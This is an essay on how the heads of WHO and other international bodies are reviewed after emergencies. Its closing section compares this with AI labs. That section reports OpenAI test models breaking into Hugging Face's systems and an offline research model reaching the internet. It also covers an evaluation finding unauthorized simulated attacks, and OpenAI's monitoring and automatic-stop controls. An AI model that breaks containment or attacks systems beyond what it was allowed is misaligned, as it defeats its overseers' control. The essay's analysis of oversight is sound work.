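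In South Sudan, by contrast, the investigation came before the call to replace a commander. Government and opposition forces fought in the capital, Juba, in July 2016, and UN peacekeepers failed to respond when soldiers attacked aid workers at a nearby compound. Ban appointed Patrick Cammaert, a retired Dutch general, to investigate. Cammaert found a lack of leadership and a chaotic response. On 1 November, the day the UN published his summary, Ban asked for the immediate replacement of the force commander, Ondieki, a Kenyan general who had started only that year.

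Kenya responded by announcing that it would withdraw its roughly 1,000 troops, and accused the UN of blaming one man for structural failures across the mission. Supporters of no-blame reviews make the same argument, and Kenya had a point, since Cammaert's criticism extended well beyond Ondieki. Ondieki had been in command for a short time and could not have caused all the mission's weaknesses, but it was reasonable to hold him accountable for how his forces responded during the fighting.

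In the third case, an independent commission that Tedros had set up reported on 28 September 2021 that aid workers had sexually abused women and girls during the Ebola response in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2018 to 2020. It identified 83 alleged abusers, at least 21 of whom had worked for WHO. Tedros announced that WHO was ending the contracts of four people and had put two senior staff members on leave. Nominations for his post had closed five days earlier. In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that a UN investigation had cleared managers accused of mishandling one complaint. This was partly because WHO's policy at the time covered only people who received its aid, and the woman involved had not received any.

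These cases involve different kinds of failure. Ending the contract of someone who abused women is very different from dismissing someone who judged an epidemic badly, and only the South Sudan case resembles the second. In all of them, an executive head had the power to act against the people concerned. The Secretary-General could order a commander's replacement within hours of a report, but nobody has comparable power over the Secretary-General. An executive head who disciplines subordinates after a crisis also has some control over how far up the blame goes, which is another reason for a panel to state the head's own part explicitly.

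### Who can remove an executive head

The rules for dismissing a head differ between organizations. The UN Charter does not say how to dismiss a Secretary-General, so in practice governments can only refuse a second term, as the United States did with Boutros-Ghali. At the IMF, the Executive Board can end a Managing Director's appointment by its own decision. WHO's Assembly can dismiss a Director-General only if WHO's Executive Board proposes it, and only for reasons of exceptional gravity.

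The most important legal limit comes from the case of José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat who headed the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons. The United States accused him of mismanagement and pressed for his removal. Bustani believed the real reason was that he was trying to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have sent international inspectors there while the US government was considering war. In April 2002, about a year into his second term, the member states voted by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to end his appointment.

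Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In *Judgment No. 2232* (2003), the tribunal ruled in his favour. It reasoned that international officials would be open to political pressure if member states could end a fixed term whenever they liked. It held that governments could remove a head in exceptional cases, but only after a fair procedure in which he could defend himself before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had not asked for his job back. The tribunal awarded him his pay for the rest of his term and €50,000 for the injury to his reputation and feelings.

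Lawyers disagree about whether the tribunal should have ruled on the matter. *Casenote*, a commentary on the case, observes that the judges set aside a decision of the organization's highest political body, and that an executive head is more than an employee. On one view, the tribunal treated a political decision by governments as an ordinary employment dispute. But the judgment left governments free to choose a new head, which they had already done. They could still dismiss a head arbitrarily, though doing so would be more expensive and embarrassing.

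The tribunal continues to limit executive heads' power to dismiss even senior colleagues. Kanth (2026) reported in *Trade* that in February 2026 the tribunal ordered the World Trade Organization to compensate two deputy heads whose contracts Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala had ended soon after she took office in 2021.

WHO accepts the same tribunal's jurisdiction, so a Director-General whom the Assembly dismissed after a critical review could bring a similar complaint. A learning review would be a poor basis for dismissal because its members may have promised witnesses confidentiality and may never have put specific criticisms to the Director-General. The Volcker committee gave people advance notice of adverse findings, which comes closer to what the tribunal requires. Even with such notice, governments would probably need to hold a separate hearing and use the panel's report as evidence.

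### One seven-year term

Since dismissal is so difficult, the Independent Panel tried to change the incentives instead. In May 2021 it recommended that the Director-General and WHO's regional directors each serve a single seven-year term, to give the Director-General more authority and independence. A head who hopes for a second term needs governments' votes, and may offend some of those governments by raising an alarm.

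The panel's argument is plausible, but the WHO cases support it only weakly. Chan could not run again in 2014, yet she waited until August to declare an emergency. Tedros decided against a declaration on 23 January 2020, during his first term. In May 2026, during his last, he declared an emergency over Ebola without waiting for the committee. His decisions fit the panel's theory, but the two outbreaks differed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much.

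A single term would also remove the only regular occasion on which governments must decide whether to keep a Director-General. At WHO this would be a small loss if Kapila is right that everyone who seeks a second term gets one. The greater risk is that a poor head would stay for seven years instead of five. Shorter single terms would avoid this, but a new Director-General would have less time to learn the job before an emergency.

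Member states have not adopted the proposal. The Global Health Platform gives the limit as two terms of five years each.

### The 2027 election at WHO

WHO's next Director-General will take office in August 2027, and past reviews seem to have had little influence on the campaign so far. Seven candidates answered governments' questions in Geneva on 18 and 19 November 2026. According to *As WHO Director-General Forum Closes, Contenders Pitch Banks, Science And Discipline* (Sassmannshausen, 2026), they agreed on scientific independence and on delivering results in countries, and differed mainly over how to pay for the organization's work. Hanan Balkhy of Saudi Arabia came closest to the reviews' subject, emphasizing accountable leadership and her record in crises in the Eastern Mediterranean.

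Money is an understandable priority because WHO is cutting a quarter of its staff in 2026. Tedros is also not a candidate, so voters cannot reward or punish him for what he did in January 2020. In Think Global Health's *WHO Elections* (2026), Summer Galloway calls for a "genuine reckoning" with the failings of global health institutions but says no single actor caused them.

Michel Kazatchkine, who served on the Independent Panel, and Ilona Kickbusch, who served on the Ebola Panel, are still raising the issue. In *Leading The World Health Organization*, they and Piot list stronger governance and accountability among the tasks the new head will face.

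Kapila gives a more personal assessment in a three-part series. In the first part, *Selecting The Next WHO Director-General* (2026), he ranks all eight WHO heads and asks readers to judge them by what was possible in their time. He later argues that electors lack a proper standard because WHO has never written a job description for its Director-General, whom its constitution calls only the "chief technical and administrative officer". In the final part he writes that accountability starts with separating the person from the organization. The Ebola Panel did not do this when it turned from discussing the Director-General's duty to discussing WHO's culture.

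Governments can still use the reviews when they choose the next Director-General. The Executive Board will choose three finalists when it meets from 25 January to 2 February 2027, and the finalists will appear at another forum on 15 March, before the Assembly votes in May. Delegates could ask each finalist whether they would have convened the Emergency Committee on Ebola in June 2014, and what evidence they would have needed. The answers would show how the next Director-General might use the power to convene the committee, though they would not hold Chan or Tedros to account.

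### How criticism of one alarm affects the next

Holding officials to account for how they handled one emergency may make them slower to act in the next. The Ebola Panel found that WHO was slow to raise the alarm West Africa badly needed in 2014 partly because critics had attacked it for declaring an emergency over H1N1 that looked needless.

The test that weighs false alarms against missed emergencies helps explain how this could happen. Suppose a head cares only about personal reputation and expects blame F for a false alarm and blame M for a missed emergency. That head will raise the alarm only if the probability of a real emergency is above F/(F + M). If the two kinds of blame are equal, the threshold is 50%, even when the harm to the world would justify acting at 2%. If missing an emergency brings nine times as much blame as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 10%. Real officials also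 care about the harm itself, so criticism would usually shift their threshold less.

The evidence from 2014 is suggestive at best. The panel lists the H1N1 criticism as one of many causes and cites no memo or witness for it. Officials who had waited too long also had a reason to mention it, because it moved some of the blame to their critics. Previous Ebola outbreaks had been small, which alone could have persuaded a careful official that an emergency was unlikely.

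The official H1N1 review probably did not make Chan cautious either. It largely defended WHO's decision to declare, and the harshest attacks came from journalists and European parliamentarians. Chan led WHO in both crises, so she knew about those attacks without reading a report. If criticism did make her cautious, a favourable verdict from a panel she had appointed was not enough to reassure her.

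Reviewers can reduce this effect by defending reasonable alarms as clearly as they criticize late ones. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel endorsed a similar "no regrets" policy, under which WHO sends staff and money at the start of an emergency and nobody is blamed if it sends too much. The policy covers resources, but a panel could apply the same reasoning to declarations. The panel would still have to criticize a head who raised alarms without good evidence, or governments would stop listening.

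By 2026, reviewers had criticized WHO for raising the alarm too late over both Ebola and COVID-19, so its leaders may have had more reason to fear declaring an emergency too late than too early. Tedros declared an Ebola emergency that May. Three days later, WHO counted 51 confirmed cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and two in Uganda, along with almost 600 suspected cases. He did not mention past reviews when he explained the decision. The disease had reached cities and killed health workers, the region was at war, and no vaccine existed, so he had strong grounds to act regardless of the earlier reviews.

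The Emergency Committee agreed with Tedros two days after he declared the emergency. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio nevertheless said that WHO had been "a little late to identify this thing" (Anderson 2026, *WHO*). Tedros replied that Rubio might not understand the Regulations, under which WHO supports national surveillance but does not replace it. WHO's experts thought the outbreak had begun about two months before anyone detected it. A review would therefore have to assess the slow detection, which depended largely on local clinics and laboratories, separately from the decision to declare an emergency, which Tedros made himself.

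## Getting the recommendations carried out

A review panel disbands once it has reported and cannot make anyone carry out its recommendations. An executive head who is willing to reorganize the staff can carry out some of them alone. Others need member states to pay more or renegotiate a treaty, and these have usually taken far longer or failed.

### The emergency fund and the reserve workforce

The H1N1 Review Committee warned in 2011 that the world was "ill-prepared for a severe pandemic". Two of its proposals would have helped WHO respond faster. One was a contingency fund of at least $100 million, which WHO could spend as soon as an emergency began instead of first appealing to donors. The other was a reserve of trained health workers who could go abroad at short notice.

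Neither existed when Guinea reported its Ebola outbreak in March 2014. WHO had become weaker, because it had cut nearly two-thirds of its emergency response unit, according to *Toward a Common Secure Future* (Gostin, Tomori and colleagues, 2016). Governments had also fallen behind on an older commitment under the International Health Regulations, which required them to have basic capacities, such as laboratories and disease surveillance, by June 2012. Of 193 states, only 64 reported that they had met this requirement, and 48 did not reply.

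The Ebola Panel concluded that the world would have been far better prepared for Ebola if it had acted on the 2011 recommendations. This is convincing about the response to the outbreak, but less so about raising the alarm. A fund could have paid for field teams in the spring of 2014, but Director-General Margaret Chan would still have had to decide that the outbreak justified sending them.

Member states agreed to create the fund in May 2015, after Ebola had killed thousands of people. *Building on the Past* (2021), a background paper by the Independent Panel's secretariat, found that governments had still not put enough money into the fund. It also lists the reserve workforce among the measures that later reviewers were still asking for.

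### Four commissions on Ebola

Ebola led to several overlapping reviews. Mackey (2016), in *The Ebola Outbreak*, compared the four main ones, which together made 84 recommendations in about seven months.

| Commission | Who set it up | Report | Members | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola Panel | WHO's Executive Board, through the Director-General | July 2015 | 6 | 21 |
| Harvard–London panel | Harvard's Global Health Institute and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine | November 2015 | 22 | 10 |
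| Commission on a Global Health Risk Framework | Independent body with the US National Academy of Medicine as its secretariat | January 2016 | 17 | 26 |
| Kikwete panel, under Tanzania's former president Jakaya Kikwete | UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon | January 2016 | 6 | 27 |

All four recommended that WHO create a centre for emergencies with its own money and some independence from the rest of the organization. Their agreement is a little less impressive because some people served on more than one of them. Julio Frenk was on the Ebola Panel and the Risk Framework commission, and Lawrence Gostin and Gabriel Leung were on the Risk Framework commission and the Harvard–London panel.

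In 2016 WHO set up its Health Emergencies Programme, a single programme across headquarters, the regional offices and the country offices. This addressed one of the Ebola Panel's main complaints, but the programme remained part of WHO's ordinary structure, under the Director-General. The Ebola Panel had wanted an independent board to oversee the new centre, and the Risk Framework commission had wanted a board of outside experts to govern it. WHO instead created the Independent Oversight and Advisory Committee, which can examine and advise on the programme but cannot run it.

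The committee continues from one crisis to the next. It issued major reports in 2017, 2019 and 2020, and could return to earlier advice that WHO or governments had ignored. But it reviews the emergencies programme and has no power over the Director-General's position.

#### From a high-level council to a monitoring board

The commissions had much less success with proposals to involve presidents and prime ministers. The Kikwete panel asked the UN General Assembly to immediately create a high-level council on public health crises. The Harvard–London panel wanted the Security Council to set up a health committee and a separate commission to assess how well the world had responded to outbreaks.

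Governments created none of these bodies. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response traced what happened to the Kikwete panel's proposal for a council. Ban set up a task force to oversee the Kikwete panel's recommendations, and in June 2017 the task force proposed a temporary, independent way of reporting on the world's preparedness instead. This became the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in May 2018. The heads of WHO and the World Bank appointed its members, although the board would need to examine WHO's own preparedness.

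In 2021 the Independent Panel again proposed a council of national leaders, but governments again did not create one. The monitoring board is due to close by early 2027, according to *The power to lead for a safer world* (Johnson Sirleaf and Clark, 2025).

#### A reform that did not predict the next crisis

WHO did adopt a better way of checking whether countries were ready for an outbreak, as the commissions had urged. It had previously relied on governments to assess themselves. Three of the four commissions wanted regular outside assessments, and the fourth, the Ebola Panel, wanted outsiders or other governments to validate the self-assessments. In February 2016 WHO introduced the Joint External Evaluation, in which national and international experts review a country's own data and then visit. Taking part is voluntary, but 98 countries had done so by May 2021.

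The Independent Panel compared the scores with death rates early in the pandemic and found that they did not predict which countries would cope best with COVID-19. A separate academic index had ranked the United States highest. The panel thought that such measures gave too little weight to political leadership, public trust and the ability to adapt. Reported deaths are an imperfect test, since countries that tested little also missed deaths, but the comparison still shows that carrying out a recommendation does not guarantee that it will work.

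### The intermediate alert

In 2015 the Ebola Panel proposed a middle level of alarm to draw attention to an outbreak before it threatened the world. The Director-General might find it easier to issue than a full declaration, because it would do less damage to trade and offend the affected government less.

Reviewers repeatedly proposed a middle level of alert. The Review Committee on Ebola favoured one in its 2016 report, but advised governments to implement the existing International Health Regulations rather than amend them. *Building on the Past* records that in 2020 WHO's oversight committee called for a graded system with clear criteria, and the monitoring board proposed intermediate triggers for action.

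When governments finally amended the Regulations in June 2024, they added a level above the existing international health emergency instead of below it. The new "pandemic emergency" is for the most serious international health emergencies, so it cannot help a Director-General who is unsure whether to declare an international emergency at all. That is still a yes-or-no decision, as it was in 2014. In May 2026, WHO announced that the Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda was an international health emergency but did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency.

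The lack of a formal middle level of alert may matter less than the reviewers thought, because a Director-General can already convene the Emergency Committee without declaring an emergency, as Chan did over MERS. A middle level would have made such a step more visible, but it could also have given a hesitant head a reason to stop there when the evidence justified a full emergency declaration.

Several other changes to the Regulations are closer to what the reviews asked for. Governments must now report clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause, and WHO can share information about an outbreak even if the affected government does not cooperate. The Emergency Committee must be open about its membership and the evidence for its advice. WHO changed its practice on disclosing members' names after H1N1, long before governments changed the rules.

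### How many recommendations governments ignored

Governments and WHO never carried out most of the recommendations that reviewers made after H1N1, according to the Independent Panel. It counted 16 reports from at least 11 high-level panels and commissions. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had already observed in its *Advice to the Independent Panel on Pandemic Preparedness and Response* that many such studies "gather dust on shelves".

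*Building on the Past* lists all 16 reports. The number of panels is 13 if each separately constituted body is counted, or 10 if the four Review Committees under the Regulations count as one. According to Practice Business, the panel itself counted 12 in its January 2021 progress report. The differences are small, and "at least 11" is a reasonable summary.

The claim that most recommendations came to nothing is much harder to check. The secretariat judged about half of them, such as "strengthening WHO", too general for anyone to establish whether they had been carried out. With only the other half open to checking, the panel could not show that most had failed unless virtually all the specific ones had. But some of those clearly succeeded, including the emergencies programme and the contingency fund.

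The background paper itself concludes more cautiously that governments and WHO had *fully* implemented only a minor part of the recommendations. That is easier to defend, since it allows for partial progress and nobody can show that they have fully implemented a vague recommendation. The paper also notes that about a third of the panels had reported only since 2019 or had not finished, so governments had had little time to act on their advice.

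Both versions support criticizing the reviewers as well as governments. When a panel tells member states to "strengthen WHO", they can claim success after almost any change. Later panels can check whether states met a more specific request, such as creating a fund of $100 million by a certain date.

### Progress after COVID-19

The Independent Panel tried to avoid the fate of its predecessors by following up its own work. Its former co-chairs and several members went on campaigning in their own time, with money from foundations for the reports and meetings. In June 2024, Clark and Johnson Sirleaf (2024), in *No Time to Gamble*, graded progress on the 2021 recommendations by colour. Their summary tables contain 29 grades:

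| Grade | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Good or substantial progress | 2 |
| Yellow | Some or notable progress | 6 |
| Orange to yellow | Between limited and notable progress | 1 |
| Orange | Limited progress | 9 |
| Red | No progress, or worsening | 8 |
| Unknown | Too little information | 3 |

The two green grades went to new WHO targets for national preparedness and to WHO's power to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval. The red ones included the council of national leaders, the single seven-year term for the Director-General and an end to political influence over senior appointments. WHO also did not get the right to investigate outbreaks in any country at short notice. The co-chairs found that governments had not even meaningfully discussed the single term.

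Clark and Johnson Sirleaf were grading the response to their own proposals, and as campaigners they had reason to stress how much remained to be done. But they explained each grade, so readers can disagree with particular ones. For example, they gave a yellow grade to the standing committee on emergencies that the Executive Board set up in May 2022, while admitting that the committee's significance was unclear.

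The grade for accountability was red, but it mainly concerned whether governments keep their promises to prepare for pandemics. Nothing in the tables would require anyone to examine a Director-General's decisions after an emergency. The panel wanted to make the office stronger and more independent, and a Director-General with more authority arguably needs more scrutiny afterwards. The Executive Board's committee could provide some of that scrutiny, since its members represent governments that can question the Director-General.

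The 2025 update by Johnson Sirleaf and Clark instead measures progress since a 2023 UN declaration on pandemics, and it has no colour grades. They found major achievements in international law but sporadic leadership and too little money. A World Bank fund for pandemic preparedness had received $2.25 billion since 2022, but poorer countries needed an extra $10 billion to $15 billion every year.

In 2015 the Ebola Panel asked governments to consider raising their compulsory dues to WHO by 5%. The World Health Assembly approved a 20% increase in May 2023, with further rises planned, and another 20% in May 2025. WHO's planned budget for 2026 and 2027 was still cut by 21%, partly because the United States had announced that it would leave the organization.

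#### The Pandemic Agreement and the UN declarations

In 2021 the Independent Panel asked governments to adopt a new convention on pandemics within six months. The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement four years later, in May 2025, but it cannot take effect until governments agree on an annex and 60 countries ratify the treaty.

The annex covers the most contentious subject, the sharing of pathogens and the benefits that come from them. Countries that find a dangerous virus would supply samples and genetic data in return for access to vaccines and other products that companies develop from them. Governments had set a deadline of May 2026, but the annex remains unfinished.

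Early drafts of the agreement contained explicit measures to hold governments to their commitments, but negotiators had removed them by mid-2024, according to Clark and Johnson Sirleaf. The amended Regulations provide for a committee on implementation. The co-chairs called it an important and friendly tool, but it cannot enforce anything. They expected states that broke the rules to face no consequences.

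The UN's declarations are weaker still. In 2023 world leaders acknowledged that governments needed to strengthen monitoring and accountability "as appropriate", and promised to meet again in 2026. Before that meeting, Johnson Sirleaf and Clark asked for a group of national leaders to keep pandemics on the agenda, and for a permanent mechanism to monitor pandemic risk and the world's readiness.

UN member states adopted a second declaration on 12 October 2026. Like the first, it is a political statement and not a treaty, so governments have no legal duty to follow it. Such declarations set goals for governments but give no forum the power to judge how an executive head handled an emergency. If the monitoring board closes by early 2027 as planned, its yearly reports will end just as governments are supposed to start acting on the new declaration.

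### The 2026 Ebola epidemic as a test

The Ebola epidemic in Congo tested what WHO had learned since West Africa. By one measure, WHO did much better, declaring an emergency at about a seventh of the number of cases. In 2014, Chan made her declaration four and a half months after Guinea's report, when governments had reported more than 1,700 cases. When Tedros declared an emergency on 17 May 2026, the latest count for Congo was 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, according to ECDC's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026), a news story from the European Union's disease control agency.

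The reforms may deserve only part of the credit for the 2026 decision. The rule that let Tedros act before the Emergency Committee met already existed in 2014, so Chan could have used it if Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had consented. The 2026 decision depended more on a different judgement by the Director-General and on more cooperative governments than on new rules.

The early declaration did not stop the epidemic. At its second meeting, in August, the Emergency Committee called the continuing rapid growth in Congo a matter of "grave concern" (WHO, *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). By 17 November the virus had killed about half as many people as the whole West African epidemic, which killed more than 11,000. WHO reported active transmission in 48 local health zones. Of the 720 deaths in the previous three weeks, 452 happened outside treatment centres, which suggests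 that many patients were never isolated or got no proper care. Insecurity was the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. WHO's latest recommendations, announced on 27 November, call for better security and faster research (WHO, 2026).

Uganda received the same alarm on the same day and quickly controlled its outbreak, with no new cases between 16 July and the committee's August meeting. This suggests that the speed of the alarm was only one of several things that determined how many people died. The comparison is not a fair test of the two governments, however, since Uganda began with two known cases and eastern Congo was at war.

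Much of the lost time came before WHO could have declared an emergency. The virus spread undetected for about two months, compared with about three in West Africa, so detection had sped up much less than the declaration had. Earlier reviews had called for better surveillance in poor countries, which depends on years of spending by many governments.

Helen Clark now argues that reviewers should pay more attention to the period before an emergency is declared. In October 2026, the Independent Panel published a report on mpox, a viral disease for which WHO declared emergencies in 2022 and 2024. At the launch, Clark said that by the time of a declaration "we're already acting too late for so many people" (Cullinan, 2026, *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'*). After the first mpox declaration, wealthy countries rolled out vaccines, but Congo, at the centre of the disease, had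 none. A new variant then spread there and led to the second declaration.

Clark's argument is a useful corrective to reviews that concentrate on one date. It can also be used to avoid asking what the executive head did, since no one person is responsible for decades of neglect. A review of the 2026 epidemic would have to examine what WHO did after 17 May as well, including whether it sent enough people and money once it had raised the alarm.

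Neither WHO nor its member states appear to have ordered such a review. Commentators have begun their own, including the former UN official Mukesh Kapila, who published the first part of *DRC's Ebola Lessons* in September. Waiting would avoid taking staff away from the continuing emergency, but no rule requires a review once it ends. Tedros leaves office in August 2027, so if governments wait until the epidemic is over, the panel may have to question a former Director-General who no longer has any duty to cooperate.

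### What makes recommendations stick

International commissions were rare until the later decades of the Cold War, when they became a "very busy" diplomatic industry, according to Evans's *Commission Diplomacy* (2013). UN Secretaries-General have relied on them more and more since the 1990s, according to the UN University's *The Rise of High-Level Panels* (2017). With so many reports, governments can easily ignore one or choose the parts they like.

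In *Building on the Past*, the Independent Panel's secretariat identifies four things that successful recommendations on outbreaks had in common: a crisis created momentum, political leaders paid attention, money became available, and the reform avoided long negotiations, especially over the Regulations. The emergencies programme had all four. The high-level council had the momentum of a crisis, but it would have needed governments to agree on a powerful new body, and many did not want it to monitor them.

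The fourth condition is partly out of date, because governments amended the Regulations in 2024. Those amendments took a pandemic that killed millions of people and about three years of work after the panel reported. A reviewer who wants quick results should still prefer changes that the executive head can make alone. But heads have the least reason to voluntarily adopt rules that constrain them, such as a duty to keep a decision log or to face a review after every emergency.

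The political scientist Jordan Tama, who has studied U.S. national security commissions, argues that they can drive reform after a crisis because their independence, standing and bipartisan agreement give them credibility that ordinary politicians lack. International panels try to get the same effect by appointing former presidents from several regions. The comparison has limits, because an American commission addresses one government that can pass a law, whereas WHO's reviewers have to persuade nearly 200 governments.

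#### Making someone reply

A panel's recommendations are more likely to be carried out if somebody is required to respond to them. In July 2026, New Zealand's government formally responded to the 63 recommendations of the country's COVID-19 inquiry. It accepted 21 in full, 36 in principle and the other 6 in part.

The reply could be read to mean that the government rejected nothing, or that it fully accepted only a third of the recommendations. Another 57% were accepted "in principle", which can mean anything from a plan awaiting money to a polite refusal. Still, the reply gives journalists and opposition parties a list they can check in a year or two. WHO's member states didn't respond to each of the Independent Panel's recommendations in this way, so the panel's former co-chairs had to work out for themselves where the recommendations stood.

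Besides replying to the Independent Evaluation Office, IMF management draws up a plan for carrying out the recommendations that the Executive Board has endorsed, and regular monitoring reports track whether management has carried them out. The Board supported all five recommendations in the euro crisis evaluation, which led to specific actions with someone responsible for them.

Managers can weaken this kind of follow-up by writing plans full of actions that are easy to complete. For example, they might respond to a recommendation to protect staff analysis from political pressure by promising a new guidance note. An auditor can mark the action complete when the note appears, even if the pressure continues. A better test is whether officials behave differently in the next crisis, but it may take a decade to find out.

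An international organization could combine these methods fairly cheaply. The governing body would answer each recommendation within a fixed time. It would give reasons for any it refused and name the official responsible for carrying out those it accepted. A standing committee would check the results each year. The Executive Board or the Assembly should answer any recommendation about the executive head's powers, because the head has a personal interest in the reply.

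### Crediting the review or the crisis

An organization that does what a panel recommended might have done so without the panel, because the disaster that leads governments to order a review also makes them want reform. Tama's finding about commissions after crises has the same problem.

The International Health Regulations of 2005 show that a crisis can lead to reform without much help from a review. The World Health Assembly had asked for a revision in 1995, but negotiations dragged on until the SARS outbreak of 2003 pushed governments to finish them quickly. Governments already had proposals to work from, and fear of another epidemic made them willing to agree.

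The emergency fund followed a similar course. A review committee proposed it in 2011, after the H1N1 pandemic had turned out to be mild, and governments did nothing until another crisis made it urgent. They created the fund in 2015, during the Ebola epidemic and before the Ebola Panel had published its final report. The 2011 committee can take some credit for the idea and the $100 million figure.

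One way to identify a review's influence is to look for changes that the crisis alone would probably not have produced. After failing as badly as it did in 2014, WHO might have reorganized its emergency staff without any review. It would have been less likely to place them under a standing committee of outsiders, which resembles the independent oversight that the Ebola commissions had requested. The commissions therefore probably had more influence on the creation of the committee than on that of the emergencies programme.

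Timing can also help show whether a panel led to a reform. If the organization decided on the reform before the panel reported, the panel is unlikely to have caused it, unless officials acted early because they expected criticism. Interviews with the people involved could help separate these possibilities, but a Director-General may prefer to describe a reform as his or her own idea, and former panel members will tend to credit the report.

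## How the heads of AI labs are reviewed today

The chief executive of a company that develops advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may also have to act before others have agreed on what to do. Some researchers want several states to build such systems together in a joint lab, which they would own and govern much as they govern WHO. No such lab exists yet, so the closest evidence on how outsiders might review its director comes from private companies, mainly OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

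### What the chief of an AI lab decides

An AI company trains a model, tests it, lets its own staff use it and then releases it to the public. At each stage, something can go wrong and the company can intervene.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, on its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI had recently learned that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be capable of very dangerous cyberattacks, and models it was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

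A lab can also cut a model off from the network or withdraw it. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model that had failed in ways earlier tests had not caught. It restored limited access after adding new tests and closer monitoring.

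Finally, the company must decide when to tell governments about an incident. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under that law and the European Union's AI Act. The chief executive must still decide how to treat borderline cases and whether to warn governments that have no such law.

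OpenAI takes advice in a similar way to WHO. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, which the company is now revising, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. But the advisers are OpenAI's own leaders, while WHO's Emergency Committee consists of outside experts.

The head of an AI lab may not make the most urgent decisions. OpenAI's August rules require the safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a real breach within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. The International Health Regulations give one person the power to declare an emergency, but someone reviewing an AI company would first have to find out who made the decision.

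### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September 2026 a research model that was supposed to work offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October.

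OpenAI explained the pause within a week. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," it wrote in a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to proceed. The company also said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out further tests. A reviewer could compare what the company had assumed with what happened, and check whether it met its own conditions before resuming.

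The delay in stopping the run is harder to judge. If the alert had top priority, staff should have stopped the run much sooner under the August rules. If it had a lower priority, the monitoring system had rated a model's escape to the open internet too low. Someone may also have ordered a stop that did not work, since OpenAI admitted that its automatic mechanisms for interrupting a run had failed. Different people would be responsible in each case, and the company's statement refers only to "we" without identifying them.

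No outside body appears to have published an assessment of the pause or of the decision to end it. The only tests Radar Digital describes are OpenAI's own, in which the company had its AI agents try to break out of its systems. OpenAI wrote in August that it intended to involve external organizations, but did not say which or when. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an evaluation on 28 September, three days before training resumed. It found that Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. That finding was relevant to whether OpenAI should resume training, but AISI did not assess the company's decision.

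OpenAI has since changed its controls. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards from training to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That figure excludes the time people take to decide, which may account for most of the September delay. The automatic stop avoids the need for a decision when a model is detected reaching the internet, but people still have to judge less obvious breaches.

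OpenAI is also producing more of the documents a later review would need. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which appeared during the pause, calls for structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. Earlier that month, OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents and introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). So far, OpenAI decides how much of this information outsiders see.

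### The review of Sam Altman's dismissal

The best-known review of an AI company's chief concerned his dismissal, not an emergency with an AI system. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days under a mostly new board. A special committee of that board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate.

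WilmerHale examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, according to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024. The firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of development. It also criticized the old directors for acting hastily, without conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. OpenAI announced on the day it published the summary that Altman would rejoin the board.

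WilmerHale's review of Altman went further towards accountability than any of WHO's reviews, because it examined a named leader's conduct and its findings went to a board that could have dismissed him. But Taylor and Summers had joined that board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding against him would have reopened a crisis that had nearly destroyed the company. OpenAI published a summary without the evidence, so outsiders could not check how WilmerHale had reached its conclusions.

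Later disclosures made that secrecy look more important. In May 2024 Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, said on a podcast that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor responded by restating the review's conclusion that safety concerns had not driven the dismissal. Both could be right if the directors had no particular danger in mind but no longer believed what Altman told them about safety. In November 2025 a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk made public the testimony of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who had also voted for the dismissal. He had sent the board's independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". These accusations come from people who had opposed Altman, and WilmerHale may have weighed them carefully, but the published summary does not show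 how.

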